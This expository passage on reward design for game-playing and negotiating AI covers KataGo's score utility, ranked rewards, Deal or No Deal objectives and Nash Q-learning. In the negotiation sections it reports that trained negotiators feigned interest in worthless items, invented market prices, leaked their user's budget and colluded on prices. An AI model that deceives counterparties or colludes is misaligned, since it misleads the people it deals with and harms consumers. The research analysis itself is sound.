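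SAI's search can make this adjustment to different degrees. At the strongest setting, it subtracts the whole lead, so every position looks even and every point matters. With this setting, SAI raised its average winning margin from 7.5 points to about 31 when playing White against a much weaker network, with very little loss of strength. But it won far fewer games against itself or a slightly weaker network.

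The obvious remedy is to play for extra points only when ahead. Morandin and colleagues tested this by applying the adjustment only in positions where SAI's chance of winning was above 70%. In games between equal networks, White's average margin rose from 8.9 points to as much as 17, and its win rate held up fairly well. With a threshold of 50%, the margin rose by up to 13 points, but White's share of wins fell from 69% to below 60%.

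### KataGo's compromise

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, adds a small reward for points to the reward for winning. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, wanted it to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. If x is the final margin, the search maximizes the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board and x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search. The arctangent levels off far from x₀, so a small chance of a huge win adds little. The constant c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. With c = 0.4, the second term lies between −0.4 and +0.4, so any win is worth at least 0.6 and any loss at most −0.6.

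On a 19×19 board with x₀ = 1, the safe move from the start of this section is worth exactly 1. For the risky move, a win by 20 is worth 1.2 and a loss by 10 about −1.13, for an average of 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 1.13 = 0.50. KataGo would play safe. (In practice, it approximates the possible scores with a normal distribution, using the average and standard deviation that its network predicts.)

However, points do more than break ties. In the same position, a sure win by 5 points is worth about 0.05 more than a sure win by 1. One percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, so KataGo would give up roughly 2.5 percentage points of winning chance to win by those 4 extra points.

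The program resets x₀ before every search to keep the steep part of the curve near the likely result. If x₀ stayed at 0, a player 40 points ahead would gain less than a fifth as much from another point.

KataGo also uses the score in a second way, which doesn't depend on wanting more points. Besides the winner, its network predicts who will own each point on the board and what the final margin will be. Three extra terms in the training loss, added to terms much like AlphaZero's, measure the errors:

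- The ownership term compares the predicted owner of each point with the actual one.
- One score term rewards a high probability for the exact final margin.
- The other score term compares cumulative probabilities, so that near misses cost less than wild ones. If a player wins by 3.5 points, a confident prediction of 4.5 has an error of 1 before weighting, while a confident prediction of 30.5 has an error of 27.

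Wu explains that a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. If it misjudged one corner, the ownership term identifies that corner. To get this information, KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning as AlphaGo Zero did, although it searches less once a game is clearly decided.

In shorter training runs, Wu removed six parts of KataGo one at a time. Removing the ownership and score predictions slowed learning the most. Without them, the full program would have needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. None of these runs removed only the reward for points, so they don't show whether that reward makes KataGo stronger or weaker.

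KataGo is still in development. According to its training site, volunteers had contributed 106 million training games by November 2026 to a run that began in 2020. Version 1.18 came out in August 2026, and the run then switched to transformers, the type of neural network that language models use. The developers think problems in training are still holding the new networks back.

A value function learned from self-play estimates results between equal players, which is a problem in handicap games. If Black starts with several extra stones, White's position looks nearly lost, even when Black is a beginner. KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, describes an option that infers from the handicap which player is stronger and makes KataGo's play safer or more aggressive to suit. By default, this option doesn't affect analysis, so people reviewing a game still get estimates for evenly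 matched players.

A solver can work out the exact score and the best moves in some endgame puzzles. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) collected such puzzles to compare KataGo with perfect play.

### Rewarding an outcome by its rank

KataGo's formula requires someone to decide how much a point is worth compared with a win. Schmidt and colleagues call it an "ad hoc curve, tuned by hand, that works well in practice". In their method, the developer only has to list the possible outcomes from worst to best. The reward for a game is then the fraction of recent self-play games that ended worse for the same side.

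Suppose a player lost five of the last ten games, by 15, 12, 8, 5 and 3 points, and won the other five by 2, 4, 7, 12 and 16. A win by 1 beats five of these results and earns 0.5. A win by 20 beats all ten and earns 1, while a loss by 10 beats two and earns 0.2. The risky move is therefore worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the player should take the risk.

Now suppose the player lost nine of the last ten games, by 1 to 9 points, and won the other by 3. A win by 1 now earns 0.9, while the risky move is worth only 0.7. The choice depends on recent training results, even though neither the position nor the developer's ranking has changed.

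Schmidt and colleagues offer a way to give winning extra weight. They treat the reward as the average result of imaginary two-game matches between the new game and each recent one. If both outcomes are wins or both are losses, the better one wins the match on a tie-break, which counts for α instead of 1. Setting α to 1 gives the plain ranking, and setting it to 0 leaves only wins and losses. With the first set of ten games, the safe move becomes the better choice when α falls below about 0.37. But choosing α means deciding again how much winning matters compared with the margin.

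The network learns to predict the outcome rather than the reward, because the reward for an outcome changes during training. The program then looks up the current rank of each possible outcome and weights it by the predicted probability. In a game where faster wins are better, for example, the network might predict a 60% chance of winning in 11 moves, a 35% chance of losing in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw. If these outcomes currently beat 80%, 30% and 50% of recent games, the position is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.61.

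Schmidt and colleagues tried this on a small chess-like game in which two kings each try to reach the far side of a 3×9 board. The program had to learn to win as fast as possible and, when losing, to delay the loss as long as possible. An agent trained on +1, 0 and −1 was slow to stop making moves that let the clock run out against a perfect player, and it never learned the best defence in lost positions. The agent that used ranks played at random at first, because it had no earlier games for comparison, but it learned perfect play about as quickly as an agent with a hand-designed reward for speed. The comparison favoured the hand-designed reward, because Schmidt and colleagues graded all the agents with that reward's formula. With α = 0.5, learning was faster at first but then stalled for a while. They named Go as a natural next step but had not tried it.

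### Beating one's own record

Ranks can also supply a win or loss when there is no opponent. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to packing problems, in which a program must fit a set of boxes into the smallest possible container. In the two-dimensional version, the score is the width plus height of an ideal square divided by the width plus height of the rectangle used. If the pieces have a total area of 100, the ideal square is 10 by 10, and a rectangle of 12 by 10 scores 20/22, or about 0.91.

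Their program trains much like AlphaZero, but it gets its win or loss by comparing each score with its last 250. If the threshold is the 75th percentile, the rule is:

- A score above the threshold counts as a win, +1.
- A score below it counts as a loss, −1.
- A score equal to it counts as a win or a loss at random.
- A perfect score of 1 always counts as a win.

As the program improves, the threshold rises, so it always competes against recent scores of its own that are well matched to its current level. Ties are broken at random because otherwise the program could keep winning by repeating its usual score.

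Laterre and colleagues compared three thresholds with training directly on the score. These are the average scores of the trained networks without tree search:

| Training target | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score itself | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| Top 50% wins | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| Top 25% wins | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
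| Top 10% wins | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

Ranking clearly helped in three dimensions. In two dimensions it made little difference, and the 75th-percentile threshold did slightly worse than the plain score. That threshold had given the best results during training, but the 50th percentile did better on larger problems.

Laterre and colleagues think ranking helps because good solutions often have similar scores. A perfect packing scores 1 and the next best might score 0.96, which is a small difference for a network to learn from. Once perfect packings are common enough, ranking gives the perfect packing +1 and the next best −1.

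Comparing the program with past results is less fair than a game between two players, who face the same position. The program may score badly because it packed badly or because it got a hard set of boxes, and both count as a loss. Laterre and colleagues had it solve the same problem several times, but this didn't help, probably because their problems were all about equally hard. They expect repeated attempts to matter more when difficulty varies widely.

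### What ranks leave out

A ranked reward does not depend on how far a score is above or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold in the packing problem is 0.90. One method always scores 0.89, so it always loses and its average reward is −1. Another scores 0.91 half the time and 0.30 the other half, so its average reward is 0. The second method gets the higher reward, although its average score is only 0.605 and a company that pays for wasted space would much prefer the first.

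In Go, ignoring the margin does no harm if the aim is to win, because a loss by 1 point and a loss by 50 count the same under the rules. In packing, however, the wasted space matters, and ranking is only a way to make learning easier. Developers can still train with ranking, but they should compare the finished systems on the original score.

Ranks are also hard to compare over time. A packing that counted as a win early in training may count as a loss later, so the win rate can stay steady even while the packings improve a lot. Laterre and colleagues therefore also tracked the original scores.

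A ranking omits how much better one outcome is than another, and this matters even more when there is more than one party. Suppose a tenant prefers lease A to lease B and the landlord prefers B to A. Their rankings don't show whether choosing A over B would help the tenant more than it would hurt the landlord, so a negotiating system designed to maximize total benefit needs estimates of how much each lease is worth to each of them.

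## Deal or No Deal: own points, joint points or the difference

Deal or No Deal is a negotiation game in which two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide it by talking. The game sets what each item is worth to each player, and each player knows only their own values. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and the values never allow both to score 10.

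After some messages, either player can end the conversation by submitting a private proposal that lists the items they claim. The other player then submits one too. If the two claims add up exactly to the pool, both players get what they claimed; otherwise, both get nothing.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, introduced this as a general-sum game in which each player tries to score as many points as possible. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, turned it into a family of games by changing only the reward. If X is a player's own points and Y the other player's, the reward is

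R = X + λY.

Setting λ = 0 gives the original game. With λ = 1, both players receive the joint total, so their interests are identical. With λ = −1, each receives their own points minus the other's, which makes the game zero-sum.

### One game, three objectives

Suppose the pool holds 1 book, 2 hats and 3 balls, with these values:

| | Book | Each hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player A** | 4 | 3 | 0 |
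| **Player B** | 1 | 0 | 3 |

One split gives A the book and both hats, for 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 points, and B the balls, for 3 × 3 = 9. If B bargains hard and A gives in, A might end up with a single hat, worth 3, while B takes everything else, worth 10. The rewards, with A's first, are:

| Objective | A gets book and hats | A gets one hat | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own points (λ = 0)** | 10, 9 | 3, 10 | 0, 0 |
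| **Joint points (λ = 1)** | 19, 19 | 13, 13 | 0, 0 |
| **Difference (λ = −1)** | 1, −1 | −7, 7 | 0, 0 |

When only their own points count, B prefers to leave A with one hat, though B gains just 1 point and A loses 7. A would still accept, because 3 points are better than nothing. When joint points count, both players prefer the first split. B needs to give A's points only a small weight λ to prefer it. B's reward is 9 + 10λ for the first split and 10 + 3λ for the second, so the first is better whenever λ is above 1/7.

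Leaving A with one hat is also wasteful, because B keeps a hat worth nothing to B. If B handed it over, A would have 6 points and B would still have 10. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal would give one player more without giving the other less. This game has two such deals: one gives A 10 points and B 9, and the other gives A 6 and B 10.

Under λ = −1, whenever the points are unequal, the player with fewer points gets a negative reward and would do better with no deal. None of the 24 ways to divide this pool gives equal points, so two players who knew all the values would never both want to agree. A player who doesn't know the other's values can still avoid a negative reward by claiming everything. If the other player claims anything, the claims clash and both get 0. Otherwise, the player who claimed everything gets +10. Since both players can guarantee themselves at least 0 this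 way, the minimax value is 0 for every pool. A value function that assumed perfect play would therefore give every game the same value at the start, which wouldn't help a player decide how to divide the items.

### The 2017 negotiators

Lewis and colleagues, at Facebook, paid crowdworkers to play the game, collected 5,808 dialogues and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily, so they tried to make it play for its own points.

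First, the network practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model, with its own points as the reward. Second, before each turn the program generated ten candidate messages, simulated five ways the rest of the conversation might go after each, and sent the one with the highest average score. That average is a value estimate, and it assumes that the other side talks and concedes like the imitation model. Go programs before AlphaGo evaluated positions similarly, by playing them out.

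People didn't:

| | Imitation model | With practice and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Own score against the imitation model** | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| **Deals with the imitation model** | 87.9% | 94.4% |
| **Own score against people** | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| **Own score per deal with people** | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| **Deals with people** | 76.5% | 57.2% |

The improved program got much better terms when it reached a deal, but it failed to reach a deal so often that its average score against people did not rise. The people's average fell from 5.8 to 4.2. The program kept rephrasing the same demand, which had worked well on the imitation model, but many people walked away with nothing rather than give in. Walking away lost them points, so they were evidently not playing only for their own points (λ = 0).

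The program also learned to mislead. In one game, the two hats were worth 5 points each to it and everything else was worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it gave up the books as if that were a concession and kept the hats, for a full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of this feigned interest. Nobody had programmed this behavior, but it raised the score, and the reward had no term for honesty.

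The researchers also found that when both sides of the practice games kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. The two copies earned points by reaching an agreement, whether or not a person could follow the conversation. The researchers therefore kept the practice partner fixed. They also trained the network on human dialogues again after every four rounds of updates from its own games.

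### Ten rounds with GPT-3.5

Seven years later, Liao and colleagues let a language model play against itself without human dialogues. They used GPT-3.5, the most capable model they could fine-tune at the time, and gave it only the rules and the objective. In each round, two copies played 500 games. Every game produced two dialogues, one from each player's point of view. The researchers kept the dialogues that scored above the round's average, trained the model on them, and started the next round with the new model.

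They ran ten rounds for each objective. To see whether the gains carried over to games with people, they invited 60 crowdworkers to play against the models under the first two objectives, paid them for each point they earned, and collected 1,175 dialogues.

| | Own points, before | Own points, after | Joint points, before | Joint points, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score with a copy** | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
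| **Score with people** | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| **Deals with a copy** | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| **Deals with people** | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| **Pareto-optimal, with a copy** | 2.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 89.6% |
| **Pareto-optimal, with people** | 8.9% | 49.0% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

The last four rows give shares of all games, including those without a deal. Joint scores count both players' points, so they run about twice as high. The best possible averages between copies are 7.5 for own points and 15 for joint points. Joint scores with people peaked at 11.6 and had begun to fall before the tenth round.

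These large gains put the model ahead of an untrained GPT-4, which scored 4.3 and 8.8 with a copy of itself. But the model had hardly become better at bargaining. Liao and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to more games ending in a deal. With people and own points, the correlation between the training round and the score was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when they left out the games without a deal. The share of deals with people that were Pareto-optimal also stayed at about two thirds, with 8.9 out of 13.3 before training and 49.0 out of 76.5 afterwards.

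The model did learn to follow the rules. Before training, it made errors such as invalid proposals in 56% of the joint-points games, and 22% of those games ended early after five errors in a row. After training, it made errors in less than 1% of games. It also invented items and contradicted what it had just agreed less often. In the own-points games, the share of messages with a false or inconsistent statement fell from 27% to 6%, as judged by GPT-4.

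A separate test suggests there are quicker ways to learn this. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human games from 2017, and it scored 4.8 with people, about the same as after ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play after that training raised the score to 5.7.

The language didn't drift into a private code this time. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for that, or that large language models may be less prone to it than the small networks of 2017. Conversations grew shorter under own points and longer under joint points, where the models often told each other exactly what their items were worth.

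### Why the zero-sum version failed

Self-play has its best theoretical guarantees in two-player zero-sum games, but the zero-sum objective, λ = −1, was the one under which it failed. The average self-play score couldn't show this because it is always 0, however well or badly the model plays. If one copy finishes a game with +7, the other finishes with −7. Liao and colleagues therefore had each round's model play 100 games against GPT-4, and found no real improvement. In early trials with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

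A shortage of examples was part of the problem. Few games ended with a positive reward, so the researchers also kept games with a reward of zero if the players had reached a deal. With so little to learn from, the model began to submit the items that the other player should get instead of its own.

Two copies with this habit can still close a deal. Suppose they agree that A will take the book and hats and B will take the balls. A then claims the three balls and B claims the book and hats. The claims add up to the pool, so the deal closes with the items swapped, and A gets 0 points and B gets 1. But if B is a person who claims the balls as agreed, both players have claimed the balls and the deal fails. The copies had settled on a convention that works only if both sides follow it, and no other players did.

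Failing to agree isn't necessarily bad play when λ = −1, since no deal gives the minimax value of 0. But this model failed because it got the form wrong when trying to close deals, not because it was turning down bad ones. Liao and colleagues conclude that their method needs a starting model that already succeeds fairly often, and for the right reasons.

### What recent negotiators train on

Most of the work since then has kept λ = 0. The rewards differ mainly in how they scale a player's own result and in the value they assign when there is no deal.

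Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on Deal or No Deal and five other tasks. Their reward rises with the player's own points, most steeply around a reference score, which is the most the player could get from a Pareto-optimal deal in which neither side would rather have the other's pile. In the game with the book, hats and balls, both Pareto-optimal deals pass this test, so the reference is 10 points for each player. By their formula, B's 9 points earn a reward of 0.75 and A's single hat earns 0.05. B gives up only one point by leaving A the book, but loses a quarter of the reward. The reference comes from an idea of fairness, but the training still pushes B to hold out for the book. Training raised the model's score in Deal or No Deal from 0.583 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to GPT-5.5's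 0.665.

When the only issue is price, the natural reward is a share of the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will take. If the buyer's limit is $50 and the seller's is $30, a price of $35 gives the buyer 15/20 = 0.75 and the seller 0.25. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer on its share, with 0 for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget. The buyer soon learned to open with offers so low that sellers kept walking away. Later it learned to combine low offers with enough persuasion to close about 92% of the possible deals. Its average reward was 0.77, against 0.40 for GPT-5.4. Joint points would be useless as a reward here, because the two shares add up to 1 at any price between the limits.

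The reward for no deal matters as much as λ. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) also rewarded the player's share of the surplus, and gave some credit for using the negotiation software correctly. But a deal at a loss and sensibly walking away both earned a share of 0, so the model had little reason to refuse a bad deal. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained the model to imitate a stronger model's games, and their smaller model's share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 had risen from 22.4% to 40.8%. Reinforcement learning restored the deals lost in the imitation stage but cut the share to 20.4%.

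Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, went further and penalized their seller 0.3 for failing to agree. The worst possible contract scored 0, so any contract was better than none. That is reasonable for a company with no other customers, but a company with many buyers would want a seller that can turn down a bad contract. Their largest model gained 0.078 over its untrained version and the smallest gained almost nothing, though a higher learning rate helped models of every size. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) includes other customers and rewards the seller for its own economic result. The seller learns to probe for the buyers who will pay most.

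Two other projects partly fit the same pattern. In *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), players trade five kinds of resources, and each tries to maximize the value of its own stock. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), models negotiate over conflicts of values, which have no points to count. A judge model scores the result, and a failed negotiation scores zero.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) compared own and joint points directly. In each round of its game, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Which player values the coins more is private information, so the players exchange messages first. If their claims add up to more than ten coins, they split the coins in proportion to their claims, so the round never fails.

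Models trained on their own points learned to claim everything. They split the coins evenly and averaged (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 points a round. Models trained on joint points left the coins to whoever valued them more and averaged 49.9, almost the maximum of 50. But when a joint-points model met an own-points model, the joint-points model scored 17.5 and the own-points model scored 50.6.

Piche and colleagues then tried a third method, Advantage Alignment, in which the weight on the other player's results is positive if the model has recently done better than expected and negative if it has done worse. In effect, λ depends on how the game has gone so far. Models trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other and lost narrowly to the own-points models, by 26.2 to 30.0. The method isn't reliable yet, since two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

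### Who is entitled to set λ?

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the objective. A company that trains and sells a negotiating agent chooses the objective for its customers, who may never learn what it is.

Hua and colleagues reasonably see such an agent as a delegate that should advance the interests of the person it represents. Before training, their model revealed its buyer's budget or price limit in 62% of its opening messages in one of the tasks. This puts the buyer at a disadvantage they never agreed to, even if it may look considerate towards the seller. Users can choose to be generous, and a tenant who expects to deal with the same landlord for years may well want λ above zero. It is much harder to see why a developer should make that choice with the tenant's money.

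A selfish player may also favor λ = 1. If both players always choose the deal with the highest joint total, each averages 7.5 points over many games, compared with an average of 6.6 across all Pareto-optimal deals. Someone who expects to be in A's position as often as in B's would do well under a rule that everybody maximizes joint points. But everybody has to follow the rule, as the score of 17.5 against 50.6 shows. A firm that runs both agents can impose it, and perhaps a marketplace can. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that a central third party that maximizes the total may become ineffective when the common interest conflicts badly with individual interests. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale also has its own reason to prefer agents that always close a deal.

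Anyone who sets λ = 1 must also decide how to scale each player's points and whether to add them at all. Deal or No Deal makes the pool worth 10 points to each player, but nobody has put a tenant's and a landlord's interests on a common scale, and doubling the landlord's points has the same effect as doubling the tenant's λ. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) also measures deals by the lower of the players' scores and by their product. If one deal gives the players 10 and 3 points and another gives them 6 each, the first has the higher sum (13 to 12), but the second has the higher minimum (6 to 3) and the higher product (36 to 30).

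X + λY leaves out people outside the negotiation. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) describes two purchasing agents that settle into a pattern of prices that benefits both their companies but raises consumers' costs. Joint points would reward this. The paper's objective starts from the agent's payoff and subtracts penalties for being exploitable, for collusion and for harm to others. In its negotiation games, however, the last penalty measures only how often talks break down, so the reward still doesn't include outsiders' losses. The weights are also set by hand for each game.

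λ doesn't cover honesty either. The 2017 program feigned interest in worthless books, and the 2026 model of Hua and colleagues made up market prices to support its offers. Hua and colleagues count this as a limitation of their training. Both models had learned to play for their own points. A user may be entitled to set λ at 0, but that doesn't entitle the agent to lie to the seller. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people tend to bargain within limits of fairness while language models tend to make concessions, even when both end up with similar totals. It recommends checking how an agent negotiates as well as what it earns. A reward computed only from the final points can't measure how the agent negotiates.

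## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: which equilibrium to evaluate

Each game of Deal or No Deal is independent of the others. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to how the other behaved last time, so even a selfish player may have good reason to cooperate. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists the first player's payoff first.

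| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

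### Why 10 and 30 are both correct

Now suppose the game goes on for ever with a discount factor of 0.9. Each player gets a discounted total of 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 if both always cooperate, and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if both always defect.

Constant defection is still an equilibrium. A player who cooperates once against a constant defector gets 0 in that round and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the rest of the game, which is less than the 10 from always defecting.

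Cooperation is also an equilibrium if the players punish defection. Suppose both cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for ever. The first to defect gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Continuing to cooperate is worth 30. These strategies are an equilibrium at any discount factor of at least 0.5. At 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defecting first is worth about 5.7.

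A milder punishment, tit-for-tat, is enough here. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Defecting once against tit-for-tat and then cooperating again yields 5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, slightly less than the 30 from always cooperating.

There are infinitely many other equilibria, and some are very unequal. For example, the players might both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds the first defects and the second cooperates. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, neither player gains by departing from it. The pattern is worth 39.5 to the first player and 15.8 to the second.

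A value function for the first player could therefore learn 10, 30 or 39.5. In the friends' evening out, all three equilibria were visible in the payoff table. Here the table has only one, and the rest exist because players can react to earlier rounds. A value function can represent them only if its input includes what happened in those rounds.

### Nash Q-learning and its variants

The first attempts to learn values for such games extended Q-learning, a method for a single agent. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how well things will turn out if the agent takes action a in situation s. With several players, a has to stand for the whole combination of their actions. After each round, player i's estimate moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, s′:

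Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[Rᵢ(s, a) + γVᵢ(s′)].

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. A single agent can use its highest Q-value in the next state as V, because it will choose the best action there. A player in a game controls only its own part of the combination of actions, so calculating V requires an assumption about how the other players will act.

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, treat the players' Q-values in a situation as a payoff table and use the payoff of a Nash equilibrium of that table:

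Vᵢ(s) ← Nashᵢ(Q₁(s), …, Qₙ(s)).

Other methods change only this line. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) uses two rules. The "friend" rule takes the player's highest Q-value in the whole table, as if the other player would help to reach it, and the "foe" rule takes the minimax value. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) uses a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended action and no player gains by choosing a different one.

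If the players remember nothing, every round is the same situation. All four cells of the payoff table then grow by the same amount, 0.9V, and the table remains a prisoner's dilemma.

| Rule | Equation | Value learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | V = 1 + 0.9V | 10 |
| **Correlated** | V = 1 + 0.9V | 10 |
| **Foe** | V = 1 + 0.9V | 10 |
| **Friend** | V = 5 + 0.9V | 50 |

None of these rules learns a value of 30. Despite its name, the friend rule leads a player to defect, because the highest payoff in the table is the 5 for defecting against a cooperator. A player who follows it expects to exploit the other forever, but two such players would both defect and get 10 each.

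Now let the players remember whether anyone has defected. If permanent defection follows any defection, that situation is worth 10. Suppose the current estimate for the situation in which nobody has defected is 30. The Q-values there are:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **First defects** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of this table, so the Nash and correlated rules need a way to select one. The estimate stays at 30 if they select cooperation and falls towards 10 if they select defection. Once it is below about 12.2, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium of the table. If every estimate starts at zero and all are updated together, learning never reaches 30, because the two situations always have equal estimates. With or without memory, the other rules give 10 for a foe and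 50 for a friend.

Hu and Wellman proved that their method converges under restrictions on the tables that arise during learning. They also tried it on two small grid games that break these restrictions. It always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values and sometimes failed in the game with three. Even so, players using it were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than players using single-agent Q-learning.

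Greenwald and colleagues have convergence proofs only for zero-sum games and games in which all players have the same interests. More than twenty years later, proofs still concentrate on these two classes. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) proves convergence for players who see only their own payoffs, but again for two-player zero-sum games and identical-interest games.

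### The debate over what such learning is for

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, objected to using an equilibrium in the update. Unlike a minimax strategy, an equilibrium strategy makes sense only if the other players follow the same equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, the players need an "oracle" to pick the same one, and if they have one, it is unclear why they should learn to coordinate at all. Shoham et al. also asked why an equilibrium of one stage should matter to players in a much longer game.

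They developed the argument in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006), which drew published replies in 2007. One of its examples is a repeated game with these payoffs, Row's first:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row plays down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for Row whatever Column does. But if Row always plays down, Column will learn to play left and Row will get 2 a round, whereas if Row keeps playing up, Column will learn to play right and Row will get 3. Column learns from Row's moves, so a method that treats Column's behaviour as fixed will miss the better result.

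In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no-regret learning can favor defection even when cooperation earns more. Suppose a player has cooperated with a tit-for-tat player for 100 rounds and earned 300 points. Regret compares this with the 500 points that constant defection would have earned against the same 100 moves, ignoring that tit-for-tat would have responded by defecting too. By this standard the player should defect, and will then earn about 1 point a round with zero regret.

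Shoham and colleagues distinguish five purposes that research on multi-agent learning might have. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, they call for different values:

- **Computing an equilibrium.** Either 10 or 30 would do.
- **Describing how people or other natural agents learn.** The value has to come from evidence about how they play.
- **Finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other.** The value is whatever those rules earn together.
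- **Controlling a team.** One designer sets the rules for both players and wants the highest total, which is 60.
- **Designing one player for a given class of opponents.** The best reply is worth 10 against a constant defector, 30 against a player who punishes defection for ever, and 50 against someone who always cooperates.

The 2003 survey called the last purpose the most suitable for AI. In later work, Shoham and Powers asked that a learning algorithm get a near-optimal result against a chosen class of opponents, get at least its guaranteed payoff against anyone else, and do well when playing copies of itself.

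Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, pursue the third purpose. They require the learning rules themselves to be in equilibrium, so that a player soon loses by switching to another rule. They prove that such rules exist, but their algorithm must compute all the Nash equilibria of the game.

Stone (2007) replied to the critique in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, arguing that game theory was too narrow a frame. A robot footballer has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and must decide what to do ten times a second with incomplete information. In principle this is a game with equilibria, but Stone saw little hope of finding one. His own robots learned more limited skills, such as how and where to pass. He added that teaching works only if the other player is learning, and that two teachers can interfere with each other. In Chicken, for instance,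 each player wants the other to give way, and both do badly if neither does.

Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that economists mainly want to predict behaviour, including whether it will resemble an equilibrium. The third purpose assumes that the learning rules start out in equilibrium, which takes for granted what economists want to explain. They agreed that researchers had focused on equilibrium too quickly and that it was pointless to study whether arbitrary learning rules converge.

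They also drew attention to who plays whom. Two players who always meet each other have reason to influence each other's future behaviour. In a large population with anonymous random partners, a player is unlikely to meet the same person again soon. Unless the players are extremely patient, it is then nearly optimal to consider only the current round, which means defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Although the payoffs and the discount factor are the same in both settings, a value function might reasonably learn a value of 30 in the first and 10 in the second.

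### Adding the other player's payoff

A developer can avoid the choice between equilibria by changing the reward. If each player receives the joint total, as with λ = 1 in Deal or No Deal, mutual cooperation gives each player 6, a single defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation has a value of 60. A smaller weight on the other player's payoff also works. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + 3λ and defecting yields 5, so cooperating is better when λ is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is better when λ is above 1/4.

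The weakness appears when the partner has a different reward. Against a constant defector, a player trained on the total will keep cooperating and earn nothing. Its value function will still give 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, because the total includes the defector's points.

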